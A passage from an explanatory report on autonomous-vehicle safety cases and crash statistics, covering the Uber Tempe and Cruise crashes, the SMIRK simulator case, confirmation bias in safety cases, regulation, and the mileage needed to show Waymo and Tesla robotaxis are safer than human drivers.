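| **Unknown** | A strange-looking vehicle that nobody tested but the car avoids anyway | A person whose category keeps changing as she crosses |

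Engineers try to shrink the sets of known and unknown hazardous situations until the remaining risk is acceptable. For known hazards, they change the software, add a sensor or exclude the situation from the operational design domain, and then test whether the change worked. They look for unknown hazards by driving on roads, running varied simulations and searching recordings. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* that any hazardous situation found this way is then handled as a known one.

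Nobody can measure the unknown hazardous area directly, because any situation they could list would already be known. Engineers can only estimate how often a car will encounter such situations. New software can also enlarge the area. After Waymo released an update in August 2025, some of its cars drove past school buses they should have stopped for, a situation the cars had usually handled correctly before.

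Whether a hazard is "unknown" also depends on whom one asks. Uber's test operators knew that people crossed Mill Avenue away from the crosswalk, but the software did not account for it. ISO 21448 describes a process for finding such gaps, which works only if the people who know about a hazard take part.

### A fragment of a safety case for pedestrians at night

The invented fragment below supports the claim that a test vehicle like Uber's avoids pedestrians on its mapped roads at night.

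- **Top claim:** The vehicle avoids pedestrians on its mapped roads at night.
- **Context:** Dry, lit roads with a speed limit of up to 45 mph. A pedestrian is anyone on foot, whatever they carry or push, and wherever they cross.
- **Strategy:** Argue over each step from the sensors to the brakes, and then over the human who must step in if one of them fails.
- **Claim 1:** The sensors detect a pedestrian at least 60 metres away. *Evidence:* night tests on a track, recordings from the road.
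- **Claim 2:** By that distance the software classifies the person as a pedestrian, and it keeps to that category. *Evidence:* results on labelled recordings.
- **Claim 3:** The software predicts when the person may enter the car's path. *Evidence:* recorded crossings, with the predicted path compared with the real one.
- **Claim 4:** The car then brakes in time, and brakes as hard as it can if it is too late to stop. *Evidence:* calculations, track tests.
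- **Claim 5:** If the software fails, the operator notices and brakes. *Evidence:* training records, video from inside the car.

Uber's software let braking build up at 5 m/s³ to a maximum of 7 m/s². Under those limits, a car at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop. Half a second of computing adds 10 metres, and a margin brings the total to 60 metres.

In Tempe, four of the five claims would have been false.

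| Claim | What happened in Tempe | Would a reviewer have passed it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection | True: radar detected Herzberg at 107 m | Yes, and rightly |
| 2. Classification | False: the software never classified her as a pedestrian | Possibly |
| 3. Prediction | False: nothing put her in the car's path until she was about 29 m away | Only with a vaguer context |
| 4. Braking | False: the software held back for a second and then did not brake fully | No |
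| 5. Operator | False: she was looking down | Quite possibly |

A careful reviewer should have rejected claim 4 without any test, because Uber's own design documents would have contradicted it.

Claim 3 depends on the context. If the context had mentioned only "pedestrians", Uber could have offered tests at crosswalks as evidence, and a reviewer might have accepted them. The words "wherever they cross" would have exposed the missing rule for people away from crosswalks.

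Claim 2 is harder to review. A detector might score 99% on thousands of recorded pedestrians, and the reviewer would have to think to ask how many were pushing something. Checking each claim separately can also miss ways that the claims fail together. Engineers often test path prediction on recordings in which every object already has the correct label. Uber's software discarded a person's earlier positions whenever the label changed, and a test with fixed labels would never have triggered this.

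Claim 5 would have seemed well supported, because Uber had training, rules and cameras for its operators. But a reviewer who asked for proof that anyone watched the recordings would have found little.

The argument would be better if it did not depend on claim 2, because software can predict a path from an object's movement alone. Writing out the fragment shows that the car depends on the object's category, and an engineer can then remove that dependence.

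### SMIRK, a safety case that anyone can check

Companies rarely publish the evidence behind a safety case. Borg and his colleagues at Swedish research institutes and engineering firms therefore built SMIRK so that they could publish its safety case in full. SMIRK is an automatic emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator. Its radar looks for an object less than four seconds from a collision, and a neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. The safety case covers this network and the software around it.

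The operational design domain is deliberately limited to a straight country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the safety case needed 34 documents and data sets, including 185 gigabytes of pictures.

The requirements address two hazards: SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for something harmless. To prevent unnecessary braking, the engineers added an anomaly check, which they call a safety cage. It uses a network trained to compress and rebuild pictures of pedestrians. The network rebuilds unfamiliar shapes less accurately, so a poor copy suggests that the object is not a pedestrian, and SMIRK ignores it.

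The final tests used simulated people and objects that the network had not met in training.

| Requirement | Network alone | With anomaly check |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise pedestrians within 80 m in at least 93% of pictures | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss at most 7% within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m in at most 0.1% of pictures | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Two or more misses in five consecutive pictures, in at most 3% of sequences | 0.13% | 2.3% |

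SMIRK gave too many false alarms without the anomaly check. Adding the check brought the system within all four limits, but it then missed about 18 times as many pedestrians at close range.

The final tests used three simulated pedestrians: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The anomaly check caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the construction worker. His miss rate within 50 metres works out at about 8%, above the 7% limit, although the average for all three is well below it.

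The check probably treated the construction worker as an unfamiliar object because nobody in the training pictures wore work clothes. Borg and colleagues tested the requirements separately for children, whom they considered the hardest group, and the system met them. But construction workers are among the people most likely to be standing on a road.

The fourth requirement, as first written, allows two or more misses in only 1% of sequences, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. The measured rate of 2.3% meets only the 3% limit.

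SMIRK was also weak when something partly hid the pedestrian. With the anomaly check, it detected 78% of these pedestrians, though the tests included only 1,031 such pictures.

In 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment every time and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 36 mph, which hardly slowed before the impact. Both drives counted as passes because the requirement was to start braking when a collision was imminent. The top claim in the night-time fragment, that the vehicle avoids pedestrians, would have failed on the same results.

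SMIRK shows that a safety case can have measured results, formal inspections and peer review, and satisfy its own requirements, even though the system recognises one group of people too rarely. This doesn't make SMIRK a bad project. Borg and colleagues warn that nobody should use it in a real car, and outsiders can find these gaps only because the data are public.

### What the companies have published

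In 2019, the year after the Tempe crash, Uber's self-driving unit published a framework in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) for arguing that its vehicles were acceptably safe on public roads. The framework divided this claim into five: the vehicle drives proficiently when everything works, stays safe when something fails, keeps improving, withstands misuse and unavoidable events, and comes from a company that people have reason to trust. The fifth claim would have covered the oversight of test operators, which the NTSB found to be poor.

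Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, bought the unit in 2021 and published a framework with the same five headings. It began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in 2025, after announcing that it had completed its safety case for that route. The public framework lists the claims a finished case must support. It leaves out most of the evidence, so an outsider can check whether Aurora considered a topic but not whether it reached the right conclusion.

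Waymo describes its approach as layered, credible and dynamic. The company defines hazards and acceptance criteria at several layers, from the hardware to the car's behaviour and the running of the service. To make the argument credible, it reviews its own claims and evidence in what it calls a Case Credibility Assessment. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarises the dynamic part as three phases: safety first emerges from development, then becomes a prediction that the company accepts, and finally gains support from experience on the road.

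The last phase is essential because at launch a company can only predict how safe its vehicles will be. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo had already promised to monitor its cars after deployment and compare their performance with the figures on which it based its approval. The school bus violations of 2025 and 2026 tested that promise. Waymo traced a fault and changed its software, but more violations followed.

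### Cruise, October 2023: a hazard in the safety manoeuvre

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who had stopped in a crosswalk because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The collision sent her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

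Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the sequence from two outside reports that Cruise had commissioned.

| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The car predicts that the pedestrian will cross its lane, and keeps accelerating |
| −5.3 | She leaves its lane; the car has gone from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The other driver's Nissan hits her in the next lane |
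| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

Braking at −0.78 seconds would have avoided her completely. The car had been tracking her and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for the possibility that two other road users might collide. The car then stopped tracking her as a pedestrian and braked only for an unidentified obstacle.

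The dragging had a separate cause. The collision detection software classified the crash as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to clear the lane and reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of another crash. Lidar worked poorly so close to the car, but a side camera captured the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The car stopped early only because a wheel was slipping against her body, and it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

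The outside investigators found no hardware or software fault, so this was the kind of hazard ISO 21448 covers. A safety case for the car would have needed a claim such as "after a collision, moving out of the lane reduces the risk". This is usually true after a scrape between two cars. But the claim assumes that nobody is under or against the car, and the engineers would have needed evidence that the car could check for this.

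The commissioned reports did not cover safety engineering, so they do not establish whether Cruise's analysis overlooked the hazard or included it and rated it too low. Either way, the car lacked an obvious safeguard, which was to wait for confirmation from remote workers before moving again. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for their confirmation could have prevented the dragging entirely. Koopman suspects that criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking traffic had encouraged Cruise to make its cars move quickly.

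Cruise staff called it an "insane hypothetical" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a crash. The full sequence, in which a Nissan struck a woman at a crosswalk and she landed in the next lane, was certainly improbable. But an analyst can identify the danger without predicting that sequence, by asking when the pull-over manoeuvre would injure somebody. One of the first answers is when a person is under the car, which can happen in many ways.

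### The charge of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases make this kind of oversight more likely. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence of safety and tend to neglect evidence against it. She thinks the regulator who reads the finished document may adopt the same outlook. She would rather engineers start from the ways a system could cause harm.

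Her critics and supporters both cite the loss of a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, which caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. All 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn it up over nearly four years, at a cost of more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry, found that the safety case "missed the key dangers".

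The inquiry traced the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The people writing the safety case documented a conclusion they already held. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety", with documents too long to read, routine outsourcing and too little input from the people who operated the aircraft. He had proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", so that authors would start by looking for danger. According to a presentation by the regulator set up after the inquiry (UK MAA, 2014), the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name.

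The Nimrod disaster alone cannot show how often safety cases fail, or whether another method would have found the aircraft's fault. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the objection that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of a project, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic and cites research that suggests a safety case free of this bias may be impossible.

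Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) report in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* that carmakers commonly write the safety argument last, once the design is finished and the evidence is in. The argument then depends on which tests the company happened to run. Finding a missing sub-claim at that stage can delay the launch, so everyone has a reason not to look for one. They recommend drafting the argument together with the first design, when changing the car is still cheap.

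### Recorded doubts, outside assessors and indicators

One reply to Leveson is to record doubts in the safety case itself. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes that engineers search for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false or inadequately supported, and record each one with their answer. It also proposes that they build counter-cases, which are arguments that the system is unsafe.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. Uber had such evidence against claim 5 of the fragment, since it had already caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. An undercutting defeater removes a reason for believing a claim without showing that the claim is false. Finding that hardly anyone in the test recordings was pushing a bicycle would undercut claim 2 in this way.

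How well the method works depends on who searches for defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) notes that finding them takes a lot of work and relies on the analysts' judgement, which can suffer from the same bias. Analysts may record and answer ten small doubts but miss a large one. Giving the search to people whose job is to find flaws in the argument should help, provided that they don't report to the manager who wants to launch the vehicle.

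Some researchers want to quantify the doubt that remains in a safety case. If the top claim needs five independent claims to be true, and each is 95% likely to be true, then the top claim is only 77% likely to be true (0.95⁵). This calculation is a useful warning against long chains of fairly good claims. However, nobody knows whether a given claim is 95% or 80% likely to be true, and *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed method gives trustworthy results in practice.

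The second reply is to use independent assessors. The Nimrod weakens this reply, because the defence company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser on its safety case. Writing on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2014) asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, the engineers who check aircraft designs for the US regulator don't suffer badly from it. The question is fair, but the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 weakened his example. A congressional inquiry criticised how much of the checking the regulator had left to Boeing's own employees.

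The third reply is to keep testing the argument after the car is on the road. UL 4600 introduced safety performance indicators for this purpose. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to one particular claim. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains that crossing the threshold means the claim is false and the safety case no longer holds as written. An ordinary performance figure, such as miles per month, can get worse without contradicting any claim.

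Some indicators, such as injuries per million miles, count harm and so reveal a problem only after harm has occurred. Others can reveal it earlier. For claim 2 of the fragment, Uber could have counted how often its software reclassified an object more than twice in three seconds. This probably happened many times on the test route without any danger, and each instance would have been a small sign that the rest of the software relied on unstable classifications. For Cruise, an early indicator might have been how often a car lost track of a person within ten metres.

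An indicator is useful only if the company acts on it. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise's chief executive called the event an "extremely rare" edge case and kept the fleet running. But the crash had already disproved the claim that the cars behave safely after a collision, and every car in the fleet relied on that claim. California's regulator suspended the company's permits three weeks after the crash, and in November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles.

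Engineers attach indicators to the claims in the safety case, so a hazard that nobody wrote down has no indicator of its own. Broader measurements, such as counting every hard brake or impact that the software did not predict, can partly make up for this gap.

### Who has to produce one

European Union rules from 2022 let authorities approve fully automated vehicles if the manufacturer demonstrates that they pose no unreasonable risk. The authorities audit the manufacturer's safety documents and test the vehicle. Loba and colleagues write that international regulation already requires manufacturers to provide a safety argument for this kind of approval.

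The UN rules of June 2026 go further and base the whole assessment on a safety case and an audit of the company's safety management. In December 2026 they were not yet binding in the countries under the 1958 agreement.

In a code of practice, the British government advises companies to write a safety case before they test automated vehicles on public roads, but the code is not law. The government was still preparing the detailed requirements for authorising vehicles under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

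The US has no federal approval of new car models. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards, and none of those standards covers the driving ability of an automated system. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would review a company's safety case. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in 2026, would make a safety case compulsory.

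China has approved automated cars through a pilot scheme since late 2023. Manufacturers in the scheme must pass tests and also show how they assured safety during development. For each model, they therefore submit much of what a safety case would contain.

Companies also have a reason to write a safety case where no law requires it. Loba and colleagues argue that safety argumentations have become the state of the art, so a manufacturer that has one is less exposed to later claims that its product was defective. But it is difficult for a company to record doubts about how its vehicle handles pedestrians in a document it may need in court, because a jury could see them. Borg and colleagues found that their industry partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, even for SMIRK, which will never be used outside a simulator.

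## What miles driven can and cannot prove

A safety case predicts how a car will perform, and driving on public roads tests the prediction. The most obvious test is to count deaths. On US roads, one person dies for roughly every 91 million miles people drive, so even a dangerous fleet can drive millions of miles without killing anyone.

### How many miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to prove themselves. Suppose a fleet causes F deaths per mile. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−Fn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below F, a company needs a distance over which a fleet that deadly would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

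e^(−Fn) = 0.05, so n = 3.0 / F

In 2013 the US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would average about three deaths over that distance. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover it.

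The result changes little with newer figures. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives 1.02, and *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the non-profit National Safety Council, gives 1.12. The second half of a year is usually deadlier, so the 2025 figure is the fairer benchmark.

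| Human benchmark | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death | Miles needed to prove a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million | 11.3 billion |
| US, 2025 | 1.10 | 272 million | 11.2 billion |
| US, first half of 2026 (NHTSA) | 1.02 | 294 million | 12.1 billion |
| US, first half of 2026 (NSC) | 1.12 | 267 million | 11.0 billion |

The human death rate used for comparison depends more on the choice of place than on the choice of year. For the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA estimated 1.55 deaths per 100 million miles in Arizona and 0.49 in Massachusetts. A fleet would need to drive 193 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower than Arizona's, and 611 million to show that it is lower than Massachusetts's.

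### Proving a 20% improvement

The last column of the table is so much larger because a fleet that is only somewhat safer than people will also kill people. Let H be the human death rate. Over n miles, average drivers would cause Hn deaths and a fleet that is 20% safer would cause 0.8Hn. The difference, 0.2Hn, has to stand out from the random variation in the fleet's own count, which is about √(0.8Hn). For 95% confidence it must be 1.645 times as large, so

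n = 0.8 × 1.645² / (0.2² × H)

Based on the 2013 fatality rate for human drivers, automated vehicles would have to drive about 5 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that their rate is 20% lower. Even then, a test of that length would miss a real 20% improvement half the time. Kalra and Paddock adjust the calculation to give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, which raises the distance to 11.3 billion miles. Detecting a 5% improvement with the same probability would take 215 billion miles.

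These distances assume that the human rate is known exactly and stays the same, but it fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, rose to 1.38 in 2021, and then fell again.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before launch, and recommend pilot schemes and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, points out that a fleet of 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks. But a company would have to put thousands of unproven cars on the road to find out whether they are safe.

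### Why a software change weakens old evidence

The formulas also assume that F stays the same for the whole distance, but companies keep changing their software. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets a major update every eight weeks, so each version drives 32 million miles. If nobody dies, the company can be 95% confident only that this version's rate is below 3.0 / 32 million, or 9.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit more than eight times the US average.

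Treating each software version as a new car is too strict, because most of the software carries over. But adding up the miles from all versions as if nothing had changed ignores the faults an update can introduce. Waymo's August 2025 release made some of its cars drive past stopped school buses, a fault that the miles driven with earlier versions did not reveal. The same problem arises when the cars move to a new city or onto freeways.

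Waymo combines the driverless miles from all versions of its system. It says that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet is growing, and that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for firm conclusions. Researchers who study emergency braking similarly pool data from different manufacturers' systems. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how safely Waymo's cars have driven so far, but much less so for judging next month's release.

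### Waymo's record on injuries

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so it takes far fewer miles to measure their rate. The best data come from Waymo, which publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes. No national rule requires companies to report mileage, and most release little or none.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares them with human drivers as follows:

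1. It takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, whoever was at fault.
2. It takes human crashes from police records in the same counties, and counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo uses, without freeways.
3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes.
4. It divides the number of crashed vehicles, not crashes, by the miles driven.

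A company records every crash its own cars are in, so its crash rate should be compared with the number of crashes each human driver is in per mile. Dividing total crashes by total miles is a common mistake. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has been in one crash in 100 miles, and the second rate is the fair comparison.

The table below shows the results with 95% confidence intervals, calculated from Waymo's counts on the simplifying assumption that the expected human figure is exact.

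| Type of crash | Expected with average drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
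| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

Rear-end crashes fell the least and make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes. They include crashes in which another vehicle hits a Waymo from behind, which the Waymo can do little to prevent.

Waymo's researchers have described the method in peer-reviewed papers. The most recent, published by Kusano and colleagues in Traffic Injury Prevention in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo, it found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists, 82% fewer with motorcyclists and 96% fewer at intersections. Waymo's newer figures cover almost five times the distance and are similar, so the early results were probably not luck. The newer figures have not been peer reviewed.

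Raw crash counts can make a growing fleet look less safe even if its crash rate has not risen. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). The fleet was growing quickly, and most of the crashes were minor. The Waymo was standing still in 82 of the 186 crashes reported in 2026 by early October.

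### How far to trust the comparison

Some independent work supports Waymo's conclusion. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The 68% figure includes crashes without injuries, so it is not directly comparable with Waymo's 82%. IIHS's president called the cars safer "on a limited scale", and the institute criticised the federal system for monitoring them.

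Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. It finds that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. However, the reports come from Waymo, and the other drivers cannot add their accounts.

The human benchmark has several weaknesses:

- **Unreported crashes.** People do not report every crash, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.
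- **Differences between cities.** The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rate is similar in both, so most of the difference between its 90% reduction in one city and 65% in the other comes from the benchmark. Waymo (2025) acknowledges in its release notes that police-reported crash rates in California are difficult to compare with those elsewhere.
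- **Time and weather.** The human mileage data are yearly averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day. None of the five cities gets much snow.
- **Average drivers.** The benchmark includes drunk and distracted people, and old cars. Waymo says nobody knows how many miles attentive drivers cover, so it cannot calculate a crash rate for a driver like NIEON, its model of an attentive human.
- **Empty cars.** A Waymo on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to injure. This probably explains little, because crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82% too, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

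In a study with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo compared liability claims over 25 million miles driven by its cars with claims for human drivers. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so having newer cars explains little of the difference.

None of these weaknesses is large enough to turn an 82% reduction into an increase. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on these streets is strong.

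The comparison covers only some kinds of harm, though. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records also don't count vehicles that made no contact. If a Waymo stops suddenly and the two cars behind it swerve into each other, the comparison may not include the crash. It also leaves out harm caused when a robotaxi blocks the street and delays an ambulance. Hawkins reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete.

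### Deaths in crashes with driverless cars

Driverless Waymos had been involved in three fatal collisions in the US by late August 2026, according to *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026). The Los Angeles Times listed the same three in October and wrote that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
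| January 2025 | San Francisco | A collision of at least five other vehicles and an empty Waymo killed one person |
| 14 September 2025 | Tempe, Arizona | A motorcyclist hit the back of an empty Waymo, fell, and was run over by another car |
| August 2026 | Dallas, Texas | An SUV hit a man crossing the road, who then collided with a Waymo in the opposite lane |

The San Francisco crash was the first fatal one to involve a car with no human driver, according to NBC Bay Area. Uber's test car in Tempe had an operator on board.

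In the 2025 Tempe crash, the Waymo was slowing to turn right into a car park and yielding to a pedestrian when the motorcycle hit its rear left corner. This account comes from Waymo's report to NHTSA, which Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces. Boing Boing (2025) reports that the driver of the other car fled.

The Dallas crash is the only one of the three in which the driverless car may have struck the person who died. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* reports the police's preliminary finding that the SUV knocked the man into the northbound lane, where the Waymo hit him. Waymo told CBS that he struck the left rear of its car, which had detected him and slowed to about 5 mph. FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*, also citing the police, says the first collision pushed him into the Waymo. The car's recordings could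 probably show whether the car hit him or he hit the car, but they are not public. These accounts also don't establish which collision killed him.

Cruise staff had considered the events of the company's October 2023 crash too far-fetched to plan for, but this very similar sequence happened to another company less than three years later.

A more recent crash might belong on the list. On 16 November 2026 in Phoenix, a speeding car hit a Waymo stopped at an intersection, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. One person, reportedly the driver of the speeding car, had life-threatening injuries.

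### Are there enough miles for a conclusion on deaths?

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock's formula requires, but the formula requires a record without deaths. Two of the three fatal crashes happened before the end of June 2026. Each observed death raises the requirement:

| Deaths observed | Miles needed to beat the 2025 US rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million |
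| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |
| 3 | 705 million |

At the 2025 US rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have resulted in about three deaths. A fleet with exactly that rate would have two or fewer deaths 43% of the time, so Waymo's two deaths are not evidence of an improvement. The 90% confidence interval for Waymo's rate is 0.13 to 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, or about an eighth of the national rate to twice that rate.

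Both deaths belong in the comparison, even though the Waymos did not cause them. The national rate includes people who died through no fault of the driver whose miles are being counted, so a company cannot exclude such deaths from its own rate and still compare the two fairly.

The national rate is also a rough benchmark, partly because it includes rural roads and freeways. It counts each death once even when several vehicles were involved, so it understates how many fatal crashes an average driver is involved in per mile. Waymo's figures for US crashes of every severity work out at about 1.8 vehicles per crash. If fatal crashes also averaged 1.8 vehicles, average drivers would be involved in about 5.4 over this distance, and would still have two or fewer by chance about 10% of the time.

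Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. It expects fewer deaths because speeding, drunk driving and distraction are leading causes of fatal crashes, and its cars avoid all three. The large drop in serious injuries supports that expectation. However, Waymo's total for serious injury or death includes only three crashes, and two of them are probably the fatal ones in San Francisco and Tempe, so this figure cannot show that deaths have fallen as much as injuries.

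Waymo's cars may soon have driven far enough to show whether their death rate is below the national average. If they reduce deaths by 80%, 572 million miles of driving would give an 87% chance of proving that it is. They had driven about half that distance by June 2026.

### What Tesla publishes

In October 2026 Tesla reported no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless robotaxi miles since January, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. Waymo's benchmark for Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, so average drivers would have had about ten over that distance, and Tesla's result is good if taken at face value.

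But Waymo calculated that benchmark for the streets where its own cars drive, while Tesla keeps its robotaxis to low-speed streets and car parks. The median speed before their reported crashes is 1 mph. Tesla's total leaves out miles with a safety monitor on board. If a company removes the monitor only where its software does well, the driverless miles will make the software look better than it is. And 3.11 million miles is far too few to draw any conclusion about deaths, since average drivers would cause 0.03 deaths over that distance.

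Cybercabs, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxis, also appear in NHTSA's data under driver assistance when a test driver supervises them. AutoGuide lists four such crashes in September 2026, one at 53 mph and two with minor injuries. Tesla redacted its descriptions of all four, so outsiders cannot tell what the software did. Waymo's published descriptions are one-sided, but readers can check them against police reports.

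Tesla's figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised) measure the software and a human driver together. If the software heads for a pedestrian and the driver brakes in time, the car records another mile without a crash. The figures may therefore show whether the combination is safe, but not how safe the software would be alone. They also have the weaknesses of Tesla's older Autopilot figures, which compared new cars, driven mostly on highways, with all cars on all roads.

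Tesla has traditionally reported miles between crashes, which can also mislead. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles between crashes halves the crash rate. Going from 750,000 to a million adds the same 250,000 miles but cuts the rate by only a quarter.

### Fewer deaths overall or no repeated failures

Suppose the miles eventually prove that driverless cars kill fewer people. Researchers still disagree about whether that would be enough.

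In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves argue against waiting for nearly perfect cars. In their model, deploying automated cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. For example, if automated cars drove a tenth of US miles and were 10% safer, they would save about 370 lives a year at the 2025 death toll, so about 3,700 more people would die during a ten-year wait.

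The argument for approving automated cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers assumes that early cars will keep improving and that their crashes will not cause a backlash that delays better ones. It also requires somebody to know that the cars are 10% safer. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, proving this for deaths would take about 50 billion miles of driving. A regulator who follows this argument will therefore have to rely on injury data, simulation and safety cases, and could approve a car that is worse than human drivers.

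Koopman and Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that the definition of safety must include legal and ethical constraints, not just a lower death toll. On this view, a company that knows its cars keep making the same avoidable mistake cannot excuse it by pointing to the lives they save elsewhere.

Such a mistake may mainly affect one small group and barely change the average. Suppose a group makes up 1% of pedestrians, perhaps people in work clothes or in wheelchairs. It would account for about one of the 93 pedestrian crashes expected with human drivers. If Waymo's cars hit members of this group three times as often as human drivers do, those three crashes could be among the seven that Waymo recorded, and the overall reduction would still be 93%. There is no evidence that this is happening, but the statistics cannot rule it out. They also leave out the school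 bus violations, because nobody was hurt.

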